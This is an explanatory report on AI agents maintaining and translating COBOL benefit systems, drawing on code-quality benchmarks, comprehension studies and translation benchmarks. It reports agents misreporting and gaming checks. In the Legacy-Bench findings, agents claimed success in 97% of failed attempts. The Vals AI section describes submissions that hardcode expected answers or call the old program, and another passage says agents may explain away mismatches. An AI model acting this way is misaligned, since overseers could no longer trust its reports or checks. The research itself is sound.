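| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |

These results cover 35 SlopCodeBench problems, and the second column is calculated from the published differences. Erosion almost disappeared and stayed low at every checkpoint.

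But an agent can also lower erosion by moving code around. The large function in the earlier example, with a complexity of 30, has 29 branches. If an agent divides them evenly among four functions, none has a complexity above 9, so erosion drops from 67% to zero even though the program has just as many branches. Chapados and colleagues tested for this by merging each function that had only one caller back into that caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But the total amount of branching had also fallen by 14% to 21%, so part of the gain was real simplification.

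The simpler code was no more likely to be correct. On SlopCodeBench, agents that received both complexity measurements and reports on untested lines scored 1.7 points lower on the hidden tests than agents that received only reminders, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers expect simpler code to help in larger systems over longer periods, but say that current benchmarks can't test this. Their expectation is reasonable, since simpler code is easier for reviewers and later agents to understand. None of these scores measures how easily a person can change the code, which other researchers have tested in a controlled experiment.

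In the same experiment, the results were less encouraging when agents updated existing Python projects to their next release. The projects began with an average erosion of 0.33, and complexity measurements lowered the final figure by only about 0.004, because an agent changes a small part of the code in each update. A tool that provides these measurements could stop an agency's agents from adding much new erosion, but it wouldn't remove what had built up over forty years unless the agency also paid for work on programs that nobody currently needs to change.

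Agents may now be able to take on that larger job. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests them on rewriting the collaborative editing part of a document tool called Proof, which had crashed repeatedly and needed a new design. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 in June 2026, while two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5. The benchmark covers only one codebase, and Every designed it, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

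Proof is also a recent product whose owners know what it should do. In an old benefit program, an odd-looking branch may be a mistake, or it may implement a 1987 amendment that still applies to a few hundred claimants. If it implements the amendment and an agent removes it, the code is cleaner but the program underpays those people. Someone has to compare the payments before and after every such change, so an agency that refactors faster needs more staff time for checking.

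## Whether people can still understand and change the code

To tell whether an odd branch in a benefit program is a mistake or implements a half-forgotten amendment, a maintainer has to know why it is there. The code shows only what the branch does. People who have worked on a program for years often remember the reason, but if an AI wrote the code, there may never have been anyone who knew it.

### Naur's theory of the program

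Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that this knowledge belongs to people and that documents can't fully capture it. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought that programmers' main achievement was a theory of how their program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation were secondary.

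Naur listed three things that programmers can do if they have the theory of a program, but not if they have only its text. They can say what each piece of code corresponds to in the real world, explain why it is written that way, and see which existing feature a requested change resembles, and so where the change belongs. For example, if asked to add a supplement for claimants with children, they may notice that it works like an existing supplement and extend that code rather than add another "if" to the main function.

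Naur's best example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full code, long notes on the design and advice from the original group. Even so, several of their proposals were patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and they overlooked features described at length in the notes. The original programmers spotted these problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Others later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it ineffective.

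Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program can still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone wants a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought a new programmer had to learn the theory by working alongside people who already had it, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", so he advised a new team to discard a dead program's code and solve the problem afresh.

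His evidence is two cases he had seen or heard about from people involved, which is too little to support "strictly impossible". Government programmers still change code whose authors left long ago. But his account fits New Jersey's mainframe, which ran for decades and was hard to change when Congress created new programmes. His advice to start afresh is harder to follow in government, where big replacement projects usually fail.

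### Retired authors and AI authors

When the people who wrote a state's COBOL programs retired, most of the understanding of how and why those programs worked left with them. Some of it usually remains available. A colleague they trained may still be there, and benefits staff may know how the system treats unusual claims even if they have never seen the code. Sometimes the agency can phone the original programmer. Veteran programmers on an emergency list, such as the one COBOL Cowboys keeps, are a weaker substitute because they know the language but not the particular program.

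A coding agent usually starts each session without what it learned in the last one, unless someone saved it. Any lasting theory of the program is therefore held by the person who requested and reviewed the change. If that person read the change closely, the agency is in much the same position as with a human author. But if they only glanced at it and saw the tests pass, the program is close to dead in Naur's sense on the day it goes live, because almost nobody understands it.

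When an AI agent writes code, an agency can keep the request, the specification and a log of everything the agent did, so a maintainer in 2050 could read what someone asked for. Old COBOL rarely has such records. The agent's stated reasons are less reliable than the rest of the record. An agency can also ask a new agent to explain a program, whether a person or an AI wrote it, as in AI documentation of COBOL. The new agent can work out what a branch does, but it can't recover an unrecorded decision behind it, such as one the legal department made by phone in 1987.

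### Handing AI-assisted code to a new developer

The most careful test of whether AI makes code harder for the next person to work with is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. The 151 volunteers who completed a task worked from home, and about 95% were professional developers.

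The experiment used RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. In phase 1, developers added a feature to its search. Those who liked working with AI used their preferred assistant, mostly GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the others worked without one. This produced 39 AI-assisted solutions and 37 unassisted ones. In phase 2, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new developers one of these solutions to extend without AI. Forty got AI-assisted code and 35 got unassisted code.

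| Result of phase 2 | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The plausible range for the 37-minute advantage of AI-assisted code runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. One developer said they had finished in under half an hour, while another took 13 hours, and much of the variation came from setting up the software and learning unfamiliar Java tools. A second analysis found a small gain in quality, about 0.1 points, when a habitual AI user had written the first version, but the first developer's skill in Java made a bigger difference.

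In phase 1, the AI users' median time was 30.7% shorter. The researchers did not assign AI at random in that phase, so part of the gap may reflect who chose to use it.

The experiment can rule out only large effects. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in phase 2 but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They would have missed a 5% slowdown, which would add up over thirty years of monthly changes. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on many people's own estimates of their time.

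The work took place between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents became common, and no participant handed the whole task to an agent. The researchers studied only one handover of one small application and did not check security. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines in phase 1, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. This is an early sign of the growth later studies measured in agents' code.

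Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that produced the quality scores. Three of the other researchers work for Equal Experts, a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The researchers published their plan in advance, which made it harder for them to choose favourable results. Completion time does not depend on CodeScene's tool.

The experiment also doesn't test Naur's main concern. Everyone in phase 2 was new to the code, so neither group had its theory, in Naur's sense. The results suggest that newcomers find AI-assisted code about as easy to pick up as other code, at least at this scale, but they don't show whether the original developers understood the code they handed over.

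### How well people know code they had AI write

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested code comprehension in 35 students, academics and developers. Each person wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

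| Code | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the AI assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The times are adjusted for experience and for differences between the tasks. People knew their AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. AI still saved time overall on these tasks, since it cut programming time by about ten minutes and checking the AI-assisted code took only half a minute longer.

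Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. They were checking code from the same session, and such memories fade. After a few years and some staff changes, nearly everyone who maintains a benefit system is reading code they have never seen, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

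Ten of the participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One, whose tests had passed, called it "a problem for my future self". In a public agency, the problem often falls to a different employee. Researchers call the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand "cognitive debt", by analogy with technical debt.

The gap is probably wider with agents, since the user writes less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their code without looking at it, except for snippets shown in the questions, and added features without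 the agent.

The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately but scored much lower on the questions. On the follow-up task, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users despite starting with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse. With the agent, students with weak web skills submitted code as accurate as that of strong students but understood it less, so a manager who judged staff by finished work could not have told them apart.

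How students reviewed the work also mattered, although these comparisons involve few people and the more careful reviewers tended to know more beforehand. Students who approved changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another request. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot users' average. Students whose agents wrote shorter code with fewer comments understood it better, so asking an agent for more comments may not help.

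Experienced developers can have the same problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) observed ten of them using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase. For eight, success at the task and understanding of the solution went together. One of the other two passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves.

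The evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI, and a study of 15 people working on existing code in which Copilot improved their performance but not their understanding of the codebase. Both studies were small and used short tasks, and neither involved a government system.

### What people learn when AI does the work

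A maintainer also needs general skills, such as tracing a fault through code that runs several operations at once. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects the learning of such skills. The study was part of a fellows programme at Anthropic, so its main finding goes against the company's interest.

The 52 participants regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. All participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding faults.

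The AI group scored about four points lower, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.01) that the researchers put at 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and the AI group scored lower at every experience level.

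The average combines people who used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
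| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious or capable people may have asked more questions. Still, the last pattern took only about five minutes longer than handing everything to the AI, so it is an easy habit to try.

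The experiment does not prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, a common reading that Goedecke questioned in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a post on his developer blog. The AI group was no slower, and the quiz, taken minutes after people first met a new library, measured what they had picked up that day, not whether they were losing skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because composing a question to a chat assistant takes some thought, but they did not test this.

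Two other studies found similar patterns outside ordinary software work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to elite contests. Because those contests forbid AI, the researchers suspect that the contests select people who use it to practise harder. The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the slower improvement.

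*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had previously been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. Others wrote down knowledge they had kept in their heads, because the agents needed it as instructions. By Naur's account, such notes can't hold everything a programmer understands about a program, but they would still help an agency whose experts are about to retire.

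### How an agency loses its knowledge without noticing

Agencies lose their understanding of code when experienced staff leave faster than new staff learn it. Retirement is the familiar cause. AI could add another by taking over the small changes that newcomers used to learn from.

A simplified example shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose a team has ten programmers, each stays ten years, and one is replaced every year. If understanding the benefit program takes three years of changing it by hand, seven of the ten understand it at any time. Now suppose agents take over two-thirds of the changes, and people learn only from the ones they make themselves. Learning then takes nine years, and eventually only one of the ten understands the program.

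The fall from seven people to one takes about nine years. Meanwhile, the team may deliver changes faster than before because the agents do more of the work. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people also learn by reviewing changes and talking to colleagues, but they learn less from both if they approve the agent's work at a glance.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that employers can easily observe how staff use the skills they already have, but records of AI use don't show whether staff are forming new ones. The available evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. An agency could check its own staff at little expense by asking them once a year to explain a recent code change, or to find an error planted in it, without AI.

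### If the maintainers are agents

Many developers would say that human understanding of the code is becoming unnecessary. They would argue that if agents make the changes, only agents need to read the code, so its readability matters no more than that of compiled machine code. One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked what the point of learning was if the AI could build the software.

There is a good case for this view. Agents don't retire, and they can read a whole codebase in hours, as Alberta's did. In Trivedi's tests, Claude completed as many tasks in untidy code as in tidy code. Agents also make rewriting less expensive, so Naur's advice to discard a dead program looks more practical. But Naur wanted the new team to build its own theory of the program by solving the problem again, which it won't do if an agent solves it.

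Agents may also understand less than this view assumes. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code, and agents' own code tends to become more tangled as they extend it. Both weaknesses may shrink as models improve, so they are a poor basis for a thirty-year plan. There are two further reasons to keep people who understand public systems, and both would hold even if agents wrote faultless code.

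The law leaves questions open, and somebody with authority has to settle them. Suppose a law raises the weekly maximum from $400 to $450 for claims "beginning on or after 1 July". A woman who qualifies for the maximum files on 28 June, and her first payable week starts on 5 July. She gets $400 a week if her claim begins when she files and $450 if it begins with her first payable week, a difference of $1,300 over 26 weeks.

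An agent asked to program the new maximum will pick one reading, perhaps without mentioning it, and if it also writes the tests, they will probably assume the same reading. The program will run without errors under either one. Choosing between them is the job of an official who answers to the legislature and the courts, and that official has to know there is a choice. The official doesn't need to read COBOL or Java, but does need a colleague who understands the program well enough to notice the question and say which claims it affects.

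The second reason is that a payment run can fail when no agent is available. The service may be down, the data may be too confidential to send to it, or the agency may have lost access to the model. Staff then have to find and repair the fault themselves, or safely rerun the previous version. Balepur and colleagues give outages and confidential work as reasons for users to understand their code.

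Staff can keep the ability to understand and change a system without every programmer knowing every line. Borg and colleagues advise organisations to decide which parts should stay under human control, and to have developers practise by hand, as pilots sometimes land without the autopilot. In a benefit system, the obvious choices are the eligibility rules, the payment calculation and the overnight run. Staff could leave more of the web pages to agents and, a few times a year, repair a planted fault in the payment code themselves.

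The agency would have to supervise any practice without AI, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without it used it anyway.

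## Translating COBOL systems with AI

An agency that is losing the people who understand its COBOL can use AI to rewrite the system in a language more programmers know, usually Java. Unless the agency decides otherwise, the new program has to pay every claimant exactly what the old one would have paid.

Writing the new code is one of seven steps in replacing a COBOL system. Before the translation, the agency inventories the old system, recovers its business rules and builds tests that record what it does. Afterward, the agency runs the two systems side by side, switches to the new one and retires the old one. AI has made reading and writing code much faster, so most of the time and risk is now in the other steps.

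### Taking inventory

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* describes how an AI starts by reading the whole codebase. It finds where each program starts, follows the calls between programs and traces how data moves between them. Its most useful findings are dependencies that the calls don't show. For example, a benefit calculation might write a file that another program reads hours later to print letters. Neither program calls the other, but if somebody widens the payment field in the file, the letters show the wrong amounts.

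Anthropic has a commercial interest in the tool, but agents that scanned 466 million lines of code for Alberta in 20 hours can certainly read a benefit system. They can map only what the agency gives them, though. Overnight runs depend on job-control files and a scheduler, which are often stored apart from the COBOL. Some old programs survive only in compiled form because their source code was lost decades ago. A COBOL program can also read the name of the next program to call from a data file, so the code alone doesn't show which program runs.

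The mainframe's logs can fill these gaps, because they record what actually ran. An agency should compare the AI's map with at least a year of logs, since some jobs, such as the one that produces annual tax forms, run only once a year.

### Recovering the business rules

The next job is to write down what the code does in terms that benefits staff can check. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) tested how well AI does this by having five models document 200 COBOL programs of roughly 300 to 5,000 lines, drawn from public collections of banking, insurance and government code.

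Their software searched each document for testable statements, such as "the premium is the base rate multiplied by a risk factor". It then ran the original program on chosen inputs to check each one. This check made up half of the score, and a document with no testable statements got zero for that half. Coverage of the program's rules, data and calls counted for 30%, and writing quality for 20%.

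The models scored between 86% and 92% overall, and 89% to 91% on the check against the running program. That suggests roughly one testable statement in ten was wrong. The researchers concluded that specialised COBOL tools do much better than general models, but Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, scored 90%, while Amazon's specialised tool scored 88%. No COBOL experts took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

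Many of the 200 programs are product demonstrations that software companies publish. They are tidier than a forty-year-old benefit system and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also matched patterns instead of running the program when the code depended on a mainframe database or transaction system, as benefit code often does.

A score of 90% may be good enough for a summary somebody reads but is also too low for a payment system. A team that works on understanding legacy applications ran Anthropic's coding agent on COBOL programs for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The team argued in TechChannel that recovering most of the rules is not enough, because the remaining ones determine whether payments are correct. If a system has 2,000 rules and the AI recovers 98% of them, it misses 40. Those are probably the unusual ones, such as an amendment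 that affects a few hundred people, and staff are least likely to notice that they are absent.

### One cent on a weekly benefit

Rounding shows how a description can be accurate and still leave out part of the rule. Suppose a state sets the weekly benefit at 1/26 of a claimant's wages in their best-paid quarter. A woman earned $769.23 a week for thirteen weeks, which comes to $9,999.99. Dividing by 26 gives exactly $384.615, and the state can't pay half a cent. In COBOL, the answer depends on one word:

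```cobol
COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = HIGH-QTR-WAGES / 26.           *> 384.61
COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT ROUNDED = HIGH-QTR-WAGES / 26.   *> 384.62
```

If a COBOL program divides high-quarter wages by 26 and stores the result in a benefit field with two decimal places, it drops the remaining digits unless the programmer writes ROUNDED. An AI that documents this calculation as "high-quarter wages divided by 26" is correct but omits the truncation, which determines the last cent. A test with wages of $10,400 would not reveal the omission, because the answer is $400.00 whether the program truncates or rounds.

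Java has an exact decimal type, BigDecimal, which can do the same calculation. Here the programmer has to choose:

```java
wages.divide(new BigDecimal("26"), 2, RoundingMode.DOWN)      // 384.61
wages.divide(new BigDecimal("26"), 2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP)   // 384.62
```

But many Java programmers, and the code that models learned from, often use the ordinary number type, `double`, instead. It stores numbers as binary fractions, so it can't represent most amounts in cents exactly. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) lists this among the hazards of leaving COBOL, whose fixed-point decimal arithmetic has no direct equivalent in most modern languages.

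With `double`, the woman's benefit depends on how the program gets her quarterly wages. If it reads the total of 9999.99 and divides by 26, the result is slightly above 384.615 and rounds to $384.62. If it adds up her thirteen weekly wages, the total is 9999.989999999998, and dividing that by 26 gives a number slightly below 384.615, which rounds to $384.61. Both versions round to the nearest cent and look right to a reviewer.

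Suppose the state pays a million claims a week and the translation rounds where the old program truncated. Dividing a whole number of cents by 26 leaves a remainder from 0 to 25, and rounding adds a cent when the remainder is 13 or more. If wages are spread evenly, rounding adds a cent to half the claims.

| Error in the new program | Claims affected each week | Cost each week | Cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
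| Every payment is one cent too high | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $520,000 |
| Rounds half up where the old program truncated | 500,000 | $5,000 | $260,000 |
| Rounds exact half-cents to the nearest even cent where the old program rounded half up | about 19,000 | about $190 | about $10,000 |

No claimant gains or loses more than 26 cents over 26 weeks, and the largest sum in the table is a tiny fraction of what the state pays out. More seriously, up to a million payments a week have not followed the agency's own rule, and the agency may have to correct them or explain them to auditors. The mismatches would also make other errors harder to find when staff compare the two systems.

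The error in the last row is easy to make because Python's standard rounding function and some of Java's formatting tools treat half-cents this way. It affects only one claim in 52, so a random set of 20 test claims would miss it about two times in three.

Some states round the benefit down to a whole dollar, which hides most of these differences but makes some of the others a hundred times larger. For example, if `double` stores a $400 benefit as a number just below 400, the program pays $399.

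### Recording what the old system does

The best way to find out how the old program rounds is to run it. In a characterisation test, programmers feed the old program a set of inputs, save the outputs and require the new program to produce the same ones. For the woman with $9,999.99, the saved answer would be $384.61 if the old code truncates, even if the manual describes a different rule.

AI is well suited to the tedious part of testing a translation, which is finding inputs that exercise every branch. An agent can read the code and write a test claim dated the day before a rule changed and another dated the day after, then do the same for every other condition. The expected answers have to come from running the old program. If the AI works them out by reading the code, the tests will repeat any mistake it made in the translation.

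The old program also has to run under the same conditions as it does in production, which are hard to reproduce off the mainframe. The tasks in Legacy-Bench use GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and only approximate the mainframe's job submission, transaction processing and databases. An agency that recorded the old program's outputs in a similar setup could save some that its mainframe would never produce.

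Sorting is a typical source of errors. IBM mainframes use a character code called EBCDIC, which puts letters before digits, while nearly every other computer puts digits before letters. Suppose a batch program matches two files by reading both in order of claim number, and some claim numbers begin with a letter. If the new system sorts one file with digits first but receives the other with letters first, the program can skip claims that appear in both. Tests won't reveal the error if every claim number in them starts with a digit.

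Privacy also creates a gap in testing. Claims contain earnings and identity numbers, so an agency may test with invented claims, which tend to be well formed. A real file may contain a 1994 record with a blank date of birth that a clerk worked around, and the old program may have a branch for it that invented claims are unlikely to test.

### How well AI translates the code

*Code Migration* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is the most detailed public test of AI translation. A model gets a working program and must reproduce its behaviour in another language without internet access. Vals AI then runs hidden tests on the result, as SlopCodeBench does. Thirty of the 40 software projects are command-line tools, each of which the model rewrites in four other languages. The other ten are COBOL systems, some open-source and some built for the benchmark, which it rewrites in Java. The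 COBOL systems involve batch runs, old file formats, terminal screens and data that persists between runs.

A separate checker gives zero to any submission that runs the original program or hardcodes the expected answers. An agency would want the same check from a supplier, since Java that calls the old COBOL would pass every comparison.

At the end of October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, passing 69.8% of the hidden tests, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. Models rarely reproduced a command-line tool completely. Only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any of the 120 translations, and it did so on six. Astra passed at least half of the tests on 89.

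Vals AI does not list a separate score for COBOL. Because the ten COBOL systems make up a quarter of the 40 projects, anyone can work it out from the other two figures:

COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × command-line score

| Model | Overall | Command-line tools | COBOL to Java (calculated) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% | $46.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7% | 67.5% | 68% | $44.36 |
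| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 65.5% | 70% | $69.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 60.1% | 40% | $112.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.6% | 52.8% | 60% | $70.97 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6% | 37.5% | 70% | $0.94 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.1% | 1.5% | 60% | $13.87 |

In the COBOL results, no model scores above about 70%, and many oddly score almost exactly 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. This pattern would arise if the leading models passed nearly every test on seven of the ten systems and none on the other three. Those three may be too hard for every current model, or their tests may be faulty. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised tests.

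If that reading is right, the result is better for an agency than 70% on every program would be. A program that fails completely is easy to spot and hand to a person, while the errors in one that is 70% right could go unnoticed. The choice of model also matters less than the overall ranking suggests, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did as well on COBOL as models costing about fifty times more. But a model can translate these systems in a few hours, and they are far smaller than Wisconsin's unemployment system, which contains 8.6 million lines.

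Results from Legacy-Bench are bleaker. Tchourakov and colleagues, who work for Factory, the seller of a coding agent called Droid, published the benchmark results in April 2026. They tested agents on hundreds of tasks in old languages, 46% of them in COBOL, and gave no credit for partly completed tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best COBOL score at 34.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.1%. Across all languages, agents succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at writing new code, and about twice as often at writing new code as at translating programs. Translating COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked.

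The source language seems to affect how hard a translation is at least as much as the target language does. The researchers say that the target language determines the difficulty, but their own results don't quite support this, since agents translated Fortran to C++ reasonably often and rarely managed COBOL to C++. Vals AI also found little difference between target languages, with average pass rates from 21.9% for Rust to 23.1% for Java.

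COBOL is particularly hard for agents because its errors are often silent. A failing Java program usually stops and reports the line where it went wrong, so the agent can fix it and try again. A COBOL program with a wrongly defined field may run to the end and print a plausible report. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong. The program still passed 24 of its 29 tests, and the agent received no sign of the error.

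In 97% of the failures, the agent claimed that it had succeeded. That figure covers only failed attempts, but it still means that an agent's claim to have finished is almost worthless as evidence. Factory has an interest in this finding, since it sells Droid, an agent designed to check its own work, and reported that Droid did better than rival agents using the same models. But the payroll example makes the finding believable. The models are from early 2026, and each had one attempt, so current agents would probably score higher.

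Scores were lowest on a third test, which covers business tasks in COBOL. GPT-5.5 passed 11% and four other models passed 9%, according to *COBOLBench*, a listing on CodeSOTA, a website that ranks benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored about 70% on Vals AI's COBOL systems, by the calculation above.

| Test | What the AI did | What the score counts | COBOL result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikita and Thiyagarajan, January 2026 | Documented programs | Accuracy and coverage combined | 86–92% |
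| Tchourakov and colleagues, April 2026 | Fixed, extended and translated programs | Tasks completed | 34.8% at best |
| COBOLBench, mid-2026 models | Business programming tasks | Tasks passed | 9–11% |
| Vals AI, October 2026 | Translated programs to Java | Hidden tests passed | About 70% for most leading models |

The tasks are different, so the table doesn't show that models improved from 11% to 70%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a program that passes 24 of 29 tests scores 83% on one kind of benchmark and zero on a stricter kind, which is the relevant standard for a payment system.

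In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* that its latest models are better at building and migrating software in languages such as COBOL and Fortran. It developed two evaluations to measure this after developers and businesses reported that models often struggled with these languages. In the first, MultiLangBench, a model builds a database engine compatible with the widely used SQLite from scratch in each of 20 languages. In the second, it translates a COBOL program into another language without changing the program's behaviour.

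The second is much closer to what an agency needs. SQLite has public documentation that a model can build from, while the only full account of a benefit program may be the program itself. A model could become very good at writing new COBOL without getting better at noticing that an old program truncates values.

None of these scores measures how easy the new code is to work with. Programmers jokingly use the name "JOBOL" for Java that copies a COBOL program line by line and keeps its cryptic names and tangled order of execution. Such code is easier to compare with the original, but it does little to help a new Java programmer understand the system. Code that an AI reorganises into a modern design is easier to read but harder to check against the old program. For the command-line tools, Vals AI has reviewers rate readability, documentation, structure and style separately, and the models that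 pass the most tests don't always get the best ratings.

### Running the two systems side by side

In parallel running, the agency gives the old and new systems the same inputs and compares their outputs, while the old system still makes the actual payments. This is the strongest check available on a translation because it uses real claims, including unusual ones, and nobody has to specify the correct outputs in advance.

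To check the translation of a weekly batch program, staff copy Friday's claim file, run it through both systems and compare the results field by field. They then have to explain each mismatch, which may come from an error in the new program or a years-old error in the original. Florida's system let certain claimants collect an overpayment twice, and a faithful translation would do the same. The usual advice is to reproduce the old behaviour first and correct it later as a separate change, so that every remaining mismatch points to a translation error. But continuing a known overpayment has legal consequences, so an official, not the programmers or the AI, should decide whether to reproduce it.

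AI can help a great deal in investigating mismatches between the old and new programs' results. If a rounding error in the new program makes half a million payments differ by a cent, an agent can trace them all to one line. Once a programmer fixes that line, the few hundred mismatches that the rounding error was hiding become visible. An agent can also group mismatches and suggest a cause for each. But it may explain a mismatch away, for example by proposing that the comparison ignore differences of less than a dollar, which would hide a real error in a small benefit. Every such exception should require staff approval.

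Running every claim catches rare cases that a sample can miss. Suppose a 1987 amendment still applies to 300 of a million claimants, and the translation left it out. A run of the full file includes all 300, while a random sample of 1,000 claims has about a 26% chance of including any of them.

A clean run gives a measurable amount of confidence. If the new system gets a proportion *p* of claims wrong, the chance of seeing no mismatches in *N* claims is

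(1 − *p*)^*N*

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *N* claims produce no mismatches falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *N*. If a million claims produce no mismatches, the true error rate is probably below three in a million, at least for claims like those in that run. A run during one week in May would miss the annual tax forms, the new maximum benefit that takes effect in July and the seasonal workers who file in November. An agency that can't wait a year to test all of these can run past files through both systems, provided it kept the files and the database as it stood at the time.

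Parallel running also misses some faults. If both systems read a wrong wage figure from the same employer file, they will calculate the same wrong benefit. Comparing payments doesn't show whether someone can read another person's claim without permission. Replaying last Friday's file is a poor test of whether the new website would survive a surge like the one in 2020, so that needs a separate load test.

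### Switching over and retiring the old system

An agency can move everyone to the new system on one day or move claimants in groups, for example new claims first and existing ones later. Moving in groups limits the damage from a mistake. But while both systems are live, programmers have to implement every change in the law in both languages and get the same result. The agency also has to keep one consistent history for any claimant who moves between groups. AI reduces the work of maintaining two systems, which makes a long overlap more practical than it used to be.

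The data must also be converted, and AI can write the programs that do it. Old COBOL files often store an amount in a packed format that fits two digits into each byte, with the position of the decimal point recorded only in the program. A conversion that misplaces the point by one digit can turn $384.61 into $3,846.10. Staff can catch errors on that scale by comparing totals before and after the conversion. Errors in a field that few programs use may go unnoticed until someone files an appeal years later.

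Returning to the old system after a failed switch is harder than it looks. If the new system pays claims for three weeks and then fails, the old one has no record of those payments unless the agency has been copying them back. Somebody has to build and test that copying before the switch, and it is tempting to skip this work when the project is late.

Agencies often never retire the old COBOL system, so they end up maintaining two. To recalculate old claims without it, an agency has to move the lapsed rules into the new system or keep a way to run the old program. An AI agent can search the logs for anything that still reads the old files. If the logs cover only six months, though, it can miss a yearly report to another agency, and that agency may be the first to notice that the system is gone.

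### The Social Security Administration's plans

The US Social Security Administration would have to take these steps on the largest scale. It pays pensions and disability benefits to around 70 million people, and its inspector general counted more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016. In 2017 the agency planned to replace its core systems in about five years, but turned to other work when the pandemic began.

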